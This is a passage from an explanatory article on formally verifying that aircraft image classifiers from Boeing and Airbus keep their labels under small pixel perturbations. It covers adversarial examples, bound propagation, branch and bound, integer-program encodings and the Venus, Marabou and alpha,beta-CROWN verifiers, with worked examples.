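# Verifying that an aircraft vision network keeps its label under small pixel perturbations

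## What does it mean to verify that a label is stable under pixel noise?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its output has a stated property for every input in a given set. In image recognition, the set is usually one photograph and all slightly altered copies of it, and the property, called local robustness, is that every copy gets the same label as the original. Aircraft manufacturers are interested in local robustness because they are trying out camera-based networks for landing and taxiing, and certification authorities may ask them to show that a little image noise does not change the label.

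The simplest job for such a network is to name an object. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studies an Airbus prototype that sorts small grey pictures cut from a taxiing video into aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative", meaning no object. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues) describes a Boeing network that distinguishes vehicles from persons and reports anything else as novel. The paper calls it an object detection system, but unlike the usual detector it only names the object and doesn't draw a box round it. In the landing system outlined in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), one stage draws a box round the runway, another picks out features such as the runway's four corners, and a last stage, which need not involve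 machine learning, calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from those features. The definitions below concern networks that name objects, because boxes and positions require properties other than a stable label.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Boeing's images are 255 by 255 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 195,075 numbers each. The Airbus network takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers each. Scaling every value to between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright) is convenient.

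A feed-forward network passes this list through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get a sum z. Most of the networks discussed here then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same small grid of weights to every patch. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same output, which makes it possible to prove things about that output.

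The last layer gives one score per class. Many networks then apply softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to one without changing their order. The label is the class with the highest score. Boeing's network also requires that score to reach a set threshold, and otherwise counts the image as novel. Either way, the network assigns one label to each image x, written label(x).

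### The ball around an image

Let x₀ be the original image, and let ε (epsilon) be the most that any single pixel value may change. With ε = 0.01, a value of 0.50 may end up anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51. All the values may change at once and independently. The set of allowed images is the ℓ∞ ball around x₀, which contains every image x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any one value. This ball is a box with one side of length 2ε for each number in the image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also restricts the values to the range from 0 to 1. Other sets limit how many pixels may change, but most verification work uses the ℓ∞ ball, according to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). The changes allowed by the ℓ∞ ball may or may not resemble those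 in images from a landing camera.

Local robustness at x₀ is then the statement

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: label(x) = label(x₀).

For a classifier that picks the label with the highest score, the margin is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The label is stable if the margin stays above zero for every image in the ball. A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an image in the ball where the margin is zero or less.

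The statement covers one network, one image and one ε. The next frame of the same video is a new x₀ and needs a new query. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers are seldom interested in a single ball and would like to know about all the relevant ones. Elboher and colleagues use the fact that results carry over between different values of ε around the same image. A small ball lies inside a larger one, so a proof at ε = 0.01 also holds at 0.005, and a counterexample at 0.005 is still a counterexample at 0.01.

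### Adversarial examples

A classifier can change its label for an image after a pixel change that a person would barely notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified images and used an optimisation, rather than random noise, to look for the smallest change that would produce a different label. It succeeded for every sample in all the networks they studied, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". They are intentional because a search selects them, but a proof over the whole ball covers both hostile and accidental changes.

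The problem is still open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0% under an attack that may change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.03. Training a network on adversarial examples helps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 defended networks on the same data and with the same ε. Under attack, they labelled 53.44% of the images correctly on average, and the best labelled 75.28%. But on unaltered images they were, on average, about 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

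### Robust, non-robust, undecided

A verifier takes the network, the image and ε, nearly always with a time limit, and each query has three possible outcomes. The result is *robust* if the verifier proves that no image in the ball changes the label, and *non-robust* if it finds an image that does, called a counterexample. The query is *undecided* if time or memory runs out first. Many tools print UNSAT for robust and SAT for non-robust because they search for a counterexample, and "satisfiable" means that one exists.

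In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the field's yearly competition scores verifiers. A correct verdict earns ten points whether or not the property holds, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. They add that the true answer to a query is generally not known beforehand.

An undecided query leaves open whether the label is stable, even when the verifier has searched for a long time and found no counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues stopped their verifier after 20 minutes per image, and on one small network for handwritten digits, a different verifier later proved robustness for 372 of the images on which theirs had run out of time. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite case, using networks trained to have known counterexamples. For one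 network design, it ran seven configurations of four well-known verifiers on 34 queries with a known counterexample, allowing 100 seconds per query, and none of the seven returned a verdict on any of them.

When the verifier leaves some queries undecided, the result is a range. For the digit network just mentioned, between 14.36% and 30.81% of test images are either already mislabeled or can be pushed into a wrong label by a permitted perturbation. The undecided images account for the whole gap. Leaving them out of the count would not help, because that assumes they resemble the images the verifier settled.

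### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports "robust" when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches one of the two verdicts. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the field, describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms.

People use incomplete verifiers because they are faster. These verifiers calculate an over-estimate of the outputs that the network can produce for images in the ball. If the over-estimate contains no wrong label, the network is robust throughout the ball. If it does contain one, the verifier cannot determine whether some image in the ball produces that label or whether the over-estimate was too loose. A complete verifier can determine this, given enough time. In practice, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, a complete verifier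 with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of its queries, although a longer limit will settle more.

A safety argument depends on the verifier being sound, but a program can be unsound even when the method it implements is sound. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to catch three established verifiers "proving" false statements. Two of them shared a software library that mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. The library's code was correct only if the patches never overlapped, and it produced wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed it. No verifier made a false claim about the plain convolutional ReLU networks in the benchmark, which is some reassurance.

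Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. The competition organisers do this in a fixed software environment, because rounding differences can flip the label of an image right on the decision boundary. A "robust" verdict has no such quick check, so users have to trust the tool or check that a second tool gives the same verdict.

### Why testing cannot replace the proof

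Testing means running the network on some of the images in the ball. Each of Boeing's pictures has 195,075 values. Even if each value could only move up by ε or down by ε, there would be 2 to the power of 195,075 possible images, a number with more than 58,000 digits, so a billion random samples would leave practically all of them untested.

If a billion random samples keep the label, then random noise of that size rarely changes it, but some image in the ball still could. For example, a single-layer classifier might compute the lead of "vehicle" over "person" as a weighted sum of the 195,075 values, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. If each value moves by the full ε in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead drops by 195,075 × 0.001 × ε, or about 195ε. If each value moves at random between −ε and +ε, the changes mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by about a quarter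 of ε. With a lead of 1 and an ε of 0.01, the worst case lowers the lead by 1.95 and flips the label. Random noise typically shifts the lead by about 0.0026, so no realistic amount of sampling would find an image that flips the label.

Real networks tolerate more random noise than worst-case noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives bounds under which the random noise a classifier withstands is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, which would be about 440 for a Boeing image. In an early demonstration with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that 51% were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as large caused every digit to be misclassified.

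In the invented one-layer classifier, the sum is enough to prove that the label is stable whenever the lead exceeds 195ε. A one-line sum doesn't work for a network with layers of ReLUs, so verifiers need solvers or careful bounds instead.

A better kind of test is an adversarial attack, which follows the network's own gradients towards a wrong label. Attacks are quick, and a successful one proves that the label is not stable, but a failed one may have missed a perturbation that changes the label. Tjeng and colleagues compared a strong attack, projected gradient descent, with exhaustive search on a digit classifier at ε = 0.4. The attack found a wrong label for 39.22% of the test images and the exhaustive search for 48.98%, so almost one image in ten had looked robust and was not. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.1, the gap was much smaller, with 4.11% for the attack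 and 4.38% for the search. One cause is numerical error. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trace overestimated robustness to gradients that the attack computes inaccurately, for example where they are close to zero.

Even a very thorough attack can miss a counterexample in a small ball. The extreme case is the set of 206 counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted in their benchmark. Neither an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps nor AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, found any of them. The benchmark's networks take at most 75 numbers as input, while Boeing's takes 195,075. Zhou and colleagues also trained the networks specifically to make the counterexamples hard to find, so the benchmark does not show how common such cases are in ordinary networks.

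### A stable label can be a wrong one

The formula compares label(x) only with label(x₀), so it does not test whether either label matches the object on the tarmac. A network that labelled every picture "vehicle" would be locally robust at every image and every ε. Something close to this happens in practice. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined was trained to withstand changes of 8/255. It labelled only 27% of the test images correctly, but they could prove that its label was stable for at least 82% of those.

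Some definitions use the true label instead of label(x₀). The two versions are equivalent when the network classifies the original image correctly, so researchers tend to verify only those images. Kouvaros and colleagues chose their 20 test images at random from those that Boeing's network had classified correctly, and Elboher and colleagues verified the 1,145 out of 1,342 that the Airbus network had classified correctly. The robustness percentages exclude the other 197 images, about 15% of the test set, and some of these may well have a wrong label that no permitted noise would change.

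## How does a verifier prove a label stable or find a counterexample?

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an image in the ball that loses the label, and proves the label stable if it rules out every possibility. It first calculates a range for the sum inside each neuron and uses these ranges to fix the ReLUs that can behave in only one way. It then searches the possible combinations of behavior for the remaining ReLUs. Tools differ mainly in how they calculate the ranges and run the search.

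A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. The original image is x₀ = (0.6, 0.4), and the network computes

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.25)

q = ReLU(0.15 − x₁ + x₂)

m = 0.1 − p − q

The label stays the same as long as the margin m is above 0. In the original image, x₁ is 0.2 brighter than x₂, both ReLUs output zero, and m is 0.1. The margin shrinks if the difference in brightness rises above 0.25, which makes p positive, or falls below 0.15, which makes q positive.

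### Negating the property

For this network, the verifier has to decide whether any pair (x₁, x₂), with each value within ε of the original, gives m ≤ 0. For a classifier with several labels, it has to check whether each rival label's score can reach the original label's score. The Airbus classifier has four labels, so each image requires three checks, and the label is stable only if none of the three rivals can reach the original label's score. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) treats the checks as separate problems, while the file format described by Ladner and colleagues joins them with "or" into a single query.

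The solvers discussed below need the question in linear form, as weighted sums compared with constants. Comparing two scores is already linear, but a threshold on a probability is nonlinear because the network calculates the probability with a softmax or a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The threshold can often be converted into one on the input to that last step. Kouvaros and colleagues do this for Boeing's landing assistant, the separate network that takes no images as input and outputs a probability of collision through a sigmoid. Their verifier does not support sigmoids, so they applied the inverse function to the threshold of 0.75, which gives about 1.10, and compared that with the sum s going into the sigmoid. The same step works for a softmax over two classes, as in Boeing's image classifier, because the probability of "vehicle" is then a sigmoid of the difference between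 the two scores.

### A range for every neuron

Interval arithmetic gets the ranges with the least computation. At ε = 0.06, x₁ lies between 0.54 and 0.66 and x₂ between 0.34 and 0.46. To find the lowest value of a neuron's sum, the verifier uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For p this gives 0.54 − 0.46 − 0.25 = −0.17. Swapping the lowest and highest input values gives the highest sum, 0.66 − 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.07. The sum inside q happens to have the same range. After the ReLU, p and q each lie between 0 and 0.07, and in a deeper network these would be the input ranges for the next layer.

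The margin is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.07 − 0.07 = −0.04. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the label can change. The calculation for other values of ε follows.

| ε | Range of the sum inside p and inside q | Interval bound on m | True minimum of m in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.09 to −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
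| 0.08 | −0.21 to 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

At ε = 0.04 the intervals prove the label stable, because they show that no image in the ball can bring m below 0.04. At 0.06 the label is still stable, but the intervals are too loose to prove it. p reaches 0.07 only when x₁ is as bright as possible and x₂ as dark as possible, while q reaches 0.07 only when the reverse is true. Interval arithmetic does not track that p and q depend on the same pixels, so it adds two worst cases that cannot occur in the same image. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, point out that the error also grows from layer to layer, because each layer starts from the previous layer's over-wide ranges.

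Even loose ranges can show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive. At ε = 0.02 both sums stay below zero, so both ReLUs output zero for every image in the ball and the margin is 0.1 throughout. A ReLU whose sum is never positive is inactive, and the verifier can replace it with y = 0. A ReLU whose sum is never negative is active, and the verifier can replace it with y = z. Both kinds are called stable, and both replacements are exact. The remaining ReLUs are unstable, meaning their sums can have either sign. With n unstable ReLUs there are 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, so proving one of them stable halves the number of combinations.

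### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Tighter ranges come from linear bounds, which the literature also calls symbolic bounds. Here the verifier bounds each neuron by a weighted sum of the pixels instead of by a number, and puts in the pixel ranges only at the end. A ReLU bends at zero, so an unstable one has no exact expression of this kind, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the sum z lies between a negative l and a positive u, the output y satisfies

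y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

y ≥ λz, for any λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line runs from zero output at z = l to an output of u at z = u. At ε = 0.06, with l = −0.17 and u = 0.07, the two ReLUs of the example satisfy

p ≤ 0.07 (x₁ − x₂ − 0.08)/0.24

q ≤ 0.07 (0.32 − x₁ + x₂)/0.24

When the verifier adds these up, the pixels cancel, leaving p + q ≤ 0.07. So m is at least 0.03, and the verifier has proved the label stable without trying any combinations.

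Bounds can be exact for a very simple network, but they can also overestimate a neuron's output. In the worked example in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025), a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 and the paper's linear bounds lower it to 3, but the neuron's true maximum is 2. These errors add up over many layers, so the computed margin of a large network may be negative when the true margin isn't.

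A verifier can carry the lines through a network in two ways. Forward propagation computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. Back-substitution starts at the neuron of interest, writes its bound in terms of the previous layer's outputs, replaces those with their own bounds, and continues until only pixels remain. Back-substitution gives tighter bounds because terms can cancel across several layers, but it takes longer. The 2025 method speeds it up by dropping a neuron from the calculation as soon as a partial substitution shows that the neuron is stable. This cut the time by up to 40% on ResNet18 and ResNet34, two large image networks, with no loss of precision, but there was little or no speedup on small networks.

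A tool can stop at this point and still settle some of its queries. Ladner and colleagues include one such tool, SuperSimple, as a baseline in the 2026 competition. SuperSimple first attacks the network to look for an easy counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes linear bounds, then recomputes them with optimised values of λ. If the bound on the margin is still not positive, SuperSimple returns "unknown", whereas a complete verifier goes on to split the problem.

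### Splitting the cases that remain

Branch and bound is the standard way to split. Suppose a verifier has only the interval bound of −0.04 at ε = 0.06. It picks an unstable ReLU, say p, and analyzes its two states separately.

If p is inactive, it contributes nothing to the margin. The other ReLU is at most 0.07, so m is at least 0.03.

If p is active, its sum is not negative, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.25. The sum inside q is 0.15 minus that difference, so it is at most −0.10, and q is zero. Since p is at most 0.07, m is again at least 0.03.

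Every image in the ball falls under one case or the other, so the label is stable. To prove this, the verifier must apply the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.25 when it bounds q. Otherwise, q could still be as large as 0.07 in the active case, and the bound on the margin would remain −0.04.

In a larger network, the verifier discards each case whose margin has a positive lower bound and splits the others on another ReLU. Each split also narrows the ranges of neurons in later layers, which may make more of them stable. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there, and a linear program can determine exactly whether the margin reaches zero. The method is therefore complete, but at worst it has to go through all 2ⁿ combinations and will probably run out of time before it finishes.

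At ε = 0.08, the splits lead to a counterexample. When p is inactive and q is active, the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.05, which is lowest in the ball at x₁ = 0.52 and x₂ = 0.48. Running the network on this input gives p = 0, q = 0.11 and m = −0.01, which confirms the counterexample.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the pixels. In the example at ε = 0.06, halving the range of x₁ at 0.60 is enough to prove the label stable, because intervals then give m ≥ 0.02 in each half. This works well with two pixels, but in an image with thousands of them, halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bound on m. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) proposed a strategy for branching on ReLUs in convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods had often failed.

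### The same search as an integer program

Instead of programming the search themselves, researchers can write the whole query as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and pass it to a general solver. Such a program consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may take any value and others must be whole numbers. An unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z), with l ≤ z ≤ u, becomes

y ≥ 0

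y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

δ ∈ {0, 1}

The variable δ switches between two cases. When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, so z cannot be negative because y cannot be. When δ = 0, the third line forces y = 0, and y ≥ z then means that z is at most zero. In each case, the constraint meant for the other case stays in the program but has no effect, because u and −l are large enough. This is usually called the big-M encoding, where M is the large constant.

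The complete program contains the range of each pixel, one equation for the sum inside each neuron, the constraints above for each unstable ReLU, y = z or y = 0 for each stable one, and the negated property m ≤ 0. Any image in the ball that changes the label gives a solution, made up of its pixel values and the neuron values the network computes from them. So if the solver shows that the program has no solution, it has proved the label stable, barring rounding errors in its arithmetic. If it finds a solution, the pixel values in that solution are a counterexample.

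The example's two switches have four combinations. At ε = 0.06, the margin is 0.1 with both ReLUs inactive and at least 0.03 with exactly one active. They can't both be active, because their sums always add up to −0.10. So m ≤ 0 is impossible and the program is infeasible. At ε = 0.08, the program has a solution with p inactive, q active and the pixels at (0.52, 0.48). The 2021 paper on branching uses a variant in which the solver minimizes the margin, and the label is stable if the minimum is above zero. In this example, the minimum would be 0.03 at ε = 0.06 and −0.01 at ε = 0.08.

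The solver again uses branch and bound, with linear programs supplying the bounds, so it doesn't normally have to try all combinations. It first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve fast. If this relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original. If it has a solution in which some δ is, say, 0.4, that solution corresponds to no real image, so the solver splits the problem into one case with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1.

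The relaxed program is closely related to the straight lines above. Eliminating δ from the third and fourth inequalities gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is exactly the upper line. At ε = 0.06 the relaxed program is therefore infeasible, and the solver doesn't need to branch. This depends on tight values of l and u. The looser values l = −1 and u = 1 would also be correct for both ReLUs, but the relaxed program would then allow p + q to reach 0.95 instead of 0.07, and the solver would have to branch. Botoeva and colleagues explain that how well branch and bound works on a network depends on the number of unstable ReLUs and on how tight their bounds are. It is therefore worth spending some time tightening the bounds before calling the solver.

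### Venus

Kouvaros and colleagues used Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London, on Boeing's networks. Venus translates a query into the big-M encoding and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. It also has two methods of its own for shrinking the search, dependency analysis and input splitting.

Dependency analysis looks for pairs of unstable ReLUs in which the state of one determines the state of the other. In the two-pixel example, q is inactive whenever p is active. Venus detects this by computing the range of each ReLU's sum when the other's sum is zero. The result is −0.10 in both cases, and because it is negative, p and q can never be active together. Venus passes this to Gurobi as a constraint, which removes a quarter of all combinations of ReLU states.

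Dependencies also exist between layers. If a later neuron subtracts one ReLU's output from another's, it must be active whenever the subtracted output is zero. Venus looks for dependencies while Gurobi is running, because each ReLU that the search has fixed tends to reveal more of them. This analysis takes time, and in tests on handwritten digits, Botoeva and colleagues found that it worked best when Venus ran it at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities during the Gurobi run.

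To split inputs, Venus tries halving each input's range, averages the number of ReLUs that become stable in the two halves, and splits the input with the highest average. It repeats this until further splits no longer seem worthwhile, then encodes each piece as a separate program.

Whether input splitting helps depends on the number of inputs. Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks with five inputs that advise unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Venus solved 170 of 172 queries, while NSVerify, an earlier tool that uses the integer program without splitting inputs, solved 6. They also tested 100 images of handwritten digits at ε = 0.05. On the images that every variant could verify, the plain encoding took an average of 38 seconds per image. Adding input splitting raised this to 43 seconds, while adding dependency analysis lowered it to 26,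 so input splitting is the less useful of the two methods for a camera network.

Boeing's image classifier has about 100,000 neurons, and Venus ran out of memory or time while writing down the integer program, before any search could start. Kouvaros and colleagues solved this by using the sparse connections in convolutional layers. The filters in the first layer cover 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, so the sum inside each neuron involves 75 pixel values. The same equation would have 195,075 coefficients, nearly all of them zero, if it were written as though the neuron were connected to the whole image. Leaving out the zeros made the program small enough to build without changing its solutions, but it didn't make the remaining search any easier.

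The 2021 version of Venus does some of the branching itself before calling Gurobi, each time choosing the ReLU whose state fixes the most others, so that Gurobi receives programs with fewer binary variables. In Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Venus also computes linear bounds for each branch, and Gurobi gets only the cases still open when the search tree reaches a set size. The Boeing network in that study had about 1.6 million non-linear elements, so even the linear bounds took a lot of computation. Venus therefore ran faster methods such as interval arithmetic first and used the slower ones only on ReLUs that the faster ones had not shown to be stable.

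### Marabou

Marabou, developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers combine a search over yes-or-no choices with a solver for a particular kind of mathematics. Marabou searches over whether each ReLU is active or inactive and uses a solver for linear arithmetic.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou sets up a query. Marabou keeps a list of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a separate list of ReLU constraints. For each ReLU with input z and output y, it adds a variable a = y − z, which is never negative. Marabou makes the ReLU active by setting the upper bound of a to zero, or inactive by setting the upper bound of y to zero. Splitting a ReLU into these two cases therefore changes one bound in each case and adds no equations. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu,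 Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that making and undoing splits by changing bounds cut the running time of the tool's built-in linear solver by more than half.

At each stage of the search, Marabou 2.0 looks for a counterexample with a procedure called DeepSoI (SoI means "sum of infeasibilities"). The procedure starts from a relaxed problem in which a ReLU's output may differ from max(0, z), adds up these differences, and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it succeeds, every ReLU constraint holds exactly, and the pixel values form a counterexample. If it fails, Marabou splits on the ReLU it estimates has the greatest effect on the total. Marabou also recomputes linear bounds at each new search state and immediately uses any improvement in the search.

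Marabou's search is designed around individual ReLUs, whereas the original Venus left the branching to Gurobi, a general integer-programming solver. Marabou can also use Gurobi, either for its linear programs or in an optional mode that computes bounds and then gives Gurobi the entire query as an integer program. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. By default it splits the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs otherwise, which fits what Botoeva and colleagues found about input splitting. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou runs on ordinary processors and needs a licence only if the user wants Gurobi.

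Older comparisons are a poor guide to Marabou's current performance. In the 2020 tests by Botoeva and colleagues, Marabou solved none of the 100 handwritten-digit queries within 24 hours, but it was then using the Reluplex search procedure. DeepSoI has since replaced Reluplex as the default.

Marabou can also write a proof of a "robust" verdict for another program to check. The proof is a tree that follows the splits, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives a statement that the variables' bounds contradict. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.06, one branch has p active and q therefore zero. A counterexample there would need m ≤ 0, and so p ≥ 0.1, but p equals x₁ − x₂ − 0.25, which the pixel ranges keep at or below 0.07. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the branches cover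 all cases. However, the proof can be very large, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

PICID, which Isac and colleagues built on top of Marabou, also uses these proofs to shorten the search. When a branch is impossible, PICID finds which earlier splits the proof relied on. If only two of thirty splits mattered, for example, it rules out that pair of choices for the rest of the search. Venus's dependency analysis gives similar constraints, but it derives them from bounds rather than from failed branches. An independent checker accepted more than 99% of PICID's proofs. The proofs don't cover the simplifications Marabou makes before the search, so users still have to trust that part of the program.

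### α,β-CROWN

A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the third tool, α,β-CROWN. It came first in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, in which neither Venus nor Marabou was ranked. It relies on linear bounds for almost everything and computes them on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do the same calculation for many cases at once.

The two Greek letters stand for numbers that the tool adjusts to tighten its bounds. The α values are the slopes λ of the lower lines. Some slopes give a much better bound on the margin than others, so the tool improves them by gradient ascent, changing them step by step in the direction that raises the bound.

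The β values let the verifier use the conditions that come from splits. If a case assumes that some ReLU is active, its sum z is at least zero, so the verifier can add β times z to any upper bound and the bound stays valid, as long as β is not negative. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.06, the sum inside q can reach 0.07 if nothing is known about p. In the case where p is active, the verifier can add β times p's sum. With β = 1, the pixels cancel and the upper bound drops to −0.10, so q is inactive. The hand calculation reached the same conclusion by applying x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.25 to q, but the verifier does so without solving a linear program. In a real network the best β is not obvious, so the verifier finds good values by gradient steps, as it does for α.

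The main practical difference from Venus is that α,β-CROWN can stop after a few gradient steps, since every permitted choice of α and β gives a correct bound, even if it isn't the tightest one. Venus uses Gurobi to solve a linear program to the end to find how low the margin can go in a given case. α,β-CROWN may have to split a case that an exact solution would have closed, but it gets through far more cases in the same time.

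Recent versions of α,β-CROWN add ways to reduce the number of cases. Ladner and colleagues list cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude solutions of the relaxed problem without excluding any real image. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that the bounds have already shown to be free of counterexamples and tightens the bounds on the rest. The developers say it more than halved both problem size and running time on one group of problems from control engineering, but they give no such figure for image classifiers. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also switch to an integer program like the one Venus uses, using its own optimised bounds as l and u for each ReLU.

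## What did the tests on Boeing's vehicle, person and airplane classifier find?

Kouvaros and colleagues ran Venus on 20 of Boeing's images at three values of ε. It proved all 20 labels stable at the smallest value but none at the largest, where it found counterexamples for ten. Boeing had developed the classifier for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA for continual assurance of vehicles and other machines with learned components. Until then, developers of complete verifiers had mostly tested them on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. A Boeing image has more than 60 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so it was very uncertain whether a complete verifier would settle any of the queries.

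### A classifier that can decline to name the object

Boeing assembled sequences of consecutive images in which an aircraft approaches an obstacle, and labelled each one as ground vehicle, person or airplane. It trained the network only on the vehicles and people. It used the airplanes as an open category, meaning an object type absent from training, to test whether the network can detect unfamiliar objects.

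The image first passes through a convolutional layer with 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and then through another with 32 filters of 3 by 3. A global average pooling layer replaces the output of each of those 32 filters with its mean over the whole picture, so only 32 numbers reach the rest of the network. A layer of 128 neurons and a layer of two neurons turn them into a score z₁ for "vehicle" and a score z₂ for "person". A softmax converts the scores into confidences y₁ and y₂, which add up to one. The network then applies this rule:

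- if y₁ ≥ t₁, the label is "vehicle";
- if y₂ ≥ t₂, the label is "person";
- otherwise the object is novel.

Higher thresholds make the network report more objects as novel, so it catches more airplanes but also raises more false alarms, in which it reports a vehicle or person as novel. Boeing chose thresholds that gave a false-alarm rate of 20% of vehicles and people and an overall error rate of 30% of images, before any noise was added.

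The paper doesn't report separately what share of airplanes the network detects as novel. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, complained that few studies report that rate directly. They developed an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, a minimum detection rate for novel objects. It needs a clean training set and a second, unlabelled set in which the share of novel objects stays below a known limit. Kouvaros and colleagues describe their aim as "risk-bounded assurance against open category instances", but local robustness doesn't bound that risk, because the network can confidently misclassify an airplane as a vehicle and keep that label under small perturbations.

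A confidence threshold catches novel objects only if the network assigns them low confidence. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a co-author of the 2018 paper, doubts that ordinary training achieves this. According to an article by the Future of Life Institute, he thinks researchers must abandon or greatly modify the dominant discriminative training methods, which teach a network to tell known classes apart. Boeing's network learned to distinguish vehicles from people, and that task does not require it to assign low confidence to an airplane.

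### Each label is a range of one number

With only two scores, the whole rule depends on the difference d = z₁ − z₂. The softmax gives

y₁ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) and y₂ = 1 − y₁.

Solving y₁ ≥ t₁ for d gives d ≥ ln(t₁/(1 − t₁)). Call this bound a. In the same way, y₂ ≥ t₂ becomes d ≤ −b, where b = ln(t₂/(1 − t₂)). The three labels are then three neighbouring ranges:

| Label | Range of d |
|---|---|
| Person | d ≤ −b |
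| Novel object | −b < d < a |
| Vehicle | d ≥ a |

This is a derivation from the published rule. The paper doesn't include it or give the values of t₁ and t₂. The derivation assumes that both thresholds are above 0.5, which makes a and b positive and prevents the ranges for "vehicle" and "person" from overlapping.

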